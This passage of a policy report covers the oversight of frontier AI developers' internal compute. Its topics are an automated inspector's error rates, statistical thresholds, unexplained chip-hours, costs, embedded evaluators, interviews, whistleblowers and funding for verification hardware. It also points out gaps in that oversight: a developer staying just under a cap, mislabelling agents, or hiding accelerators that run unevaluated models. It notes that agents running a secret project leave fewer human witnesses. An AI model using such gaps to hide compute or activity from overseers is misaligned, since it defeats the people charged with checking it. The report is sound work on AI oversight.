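The correction widens the margin to about 1.7 points. If the inspector actually flags 7% of other work instead of 5%, the corrected estimate is 21.8%. Checking 30,000 records would reduce the sampling margin to less than half a point but would not fix this error.

Testing the inspector would be more useful. To measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, the regulator needs about 1,800 sessions that experienced engineers have labelled as non-research. It needs about the same number of research sessions to measure the detection rate as precisely.

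The regulator could also stop the inspector from judging training jobs. If re-runs have already confirmed that half the compute was training, only 30% of the total is left for the inspector to flag wrongly. This lowers the uncorrected result from 23% to 20.5%.

Even with the correct error rates, a developer at exactly 20% would get an estimate above 20% in about half of all months. The regulator might therefore investigate only when the estimate exceeds about 22%, which sampling error alone would cause in fewer than one month in 40. A developer could exploit this by staying at 21%, but the regulator would see the excess in the average over a year.

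### Accounting for the last 1%

If the records explain 99% of the fleet's chip-hours in a 30-day month, 720,000 chip-hours are unexplained, equal to 1,000 accelerators running all month. About 30 of the 3,000 random checks would find an accelerator with no record for that moment. Some of these accelerators would have been idle or awaiting repair.

The first rule needs much more complete records than the second. At 40 agents per accelerator, the missing 1,000 accelerators could run 40,000 agents on an unevaluated model, but they could raise the research agents' share only from 20% to 21%.

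At a rental price of $2 an hour, this fleet would cost about $1.75 billion a year. A 3% slowdown on the 50,000 inference accelerators would waste about $26 million of that. Storing their traffic would cost around €11 million, by Cankaya and colleagues' estimate. Neither cost is large for a company of this size, but these figures leave out staff, the checking rooms and the development of the equipment.

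### What people can add

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside the company. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to place staff in frontier AI companies so that the government knows about their main research projects, internal models and attitudes to risk. An evaluator at the hypothetical developer could ask why a team needs a new model, or see that a "shared tools" project is really speeding up training. Hardware provides almost no evidence of such plans. But a few evaluators can't follow tens of thousands of agents, and they depend on the company for access. Random sampling would let them read sessions that the company didn't select.

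Interviews could help explain discrepancies. If 720,000 chip-hours are missing, inspectors could separately interview the people who schedule jobs, repair servers and manage research budgets. Baker and colleagues think inconsistent answers could expose many kinds of violation, but only if the people involved can't lie convincingly. They say better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

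Whistleblowers can report things that no installed device can measure, such as a secret building or an instruction to mislabel agents. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple to set up, but how well the programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. California's SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's work creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen these protections.

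Automation may weaken this safeguard because, as agents take over more of the research, fewer employees need to know about a secret project and so fewer can report it. Hardware records then become more valuable, since agents leave traces on the chips even when no person is watching. A regulator could start with evaluators, interviews and protected reporting channels while engineers finish the taps and sensors.

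### Who would pay, and why a developer might agree

Developing the equipment requires expensive hardware before there is anything to sell. IFP says a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, while an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. It expects the market to do too little of this development because no company has the right mix of skills and incentives. Its proposed AI Verification Consortium would bring together CAISI, AI companies and philanthropists. Companies would contribute hardware, philanthropists would fund prizes, and the US research agencies DARPA and NSF would support earlier-stage work. The head of Amodo, writing as tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, wants the British government to join existing projects and then start its own. His company could benefit if it did. Once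 the equipment worked, the developer would probably pay to run it, much as companies pay for financial audits.

IFP compares today's AI market to the market for used cars before the odometer, when buyers could not tell how far a car had travelled. Hardware verification could similarly let a developer prove claims about its models, and some of the same technology would protect its weights from theft. Proving claims to customers is a good reason to verify the model they use, but a weaker reason to verify internal use, since most customers have little interest in how much compute goes to research agents.

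A developer may care more about what its rivals are doing. A company that limits its research agents could fall behind, but it might accept a cap if it could confirm that its competitors were obeying the same cap. IFP makes this argument for security measures that cost too much for one company but would be worthwhile if every company adopted them. It also warns that rules enforced only in the United States could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, so some developers may insist on an international agreement first.

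Ansari expects voluntary schemes to go no further than measures such as cloud records, attestation and companies' own access controls. Taps, inspections and a complete inventory would probably need a law or a binding agreement between companies. A regulator could encourage developers to install the equipment by offering them fewer routine inspections. IFP expects that, without better technology, governments that want a reliable international agreement will depend on large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns. Either would cost a developer far more than a few per cent of its computing budget.
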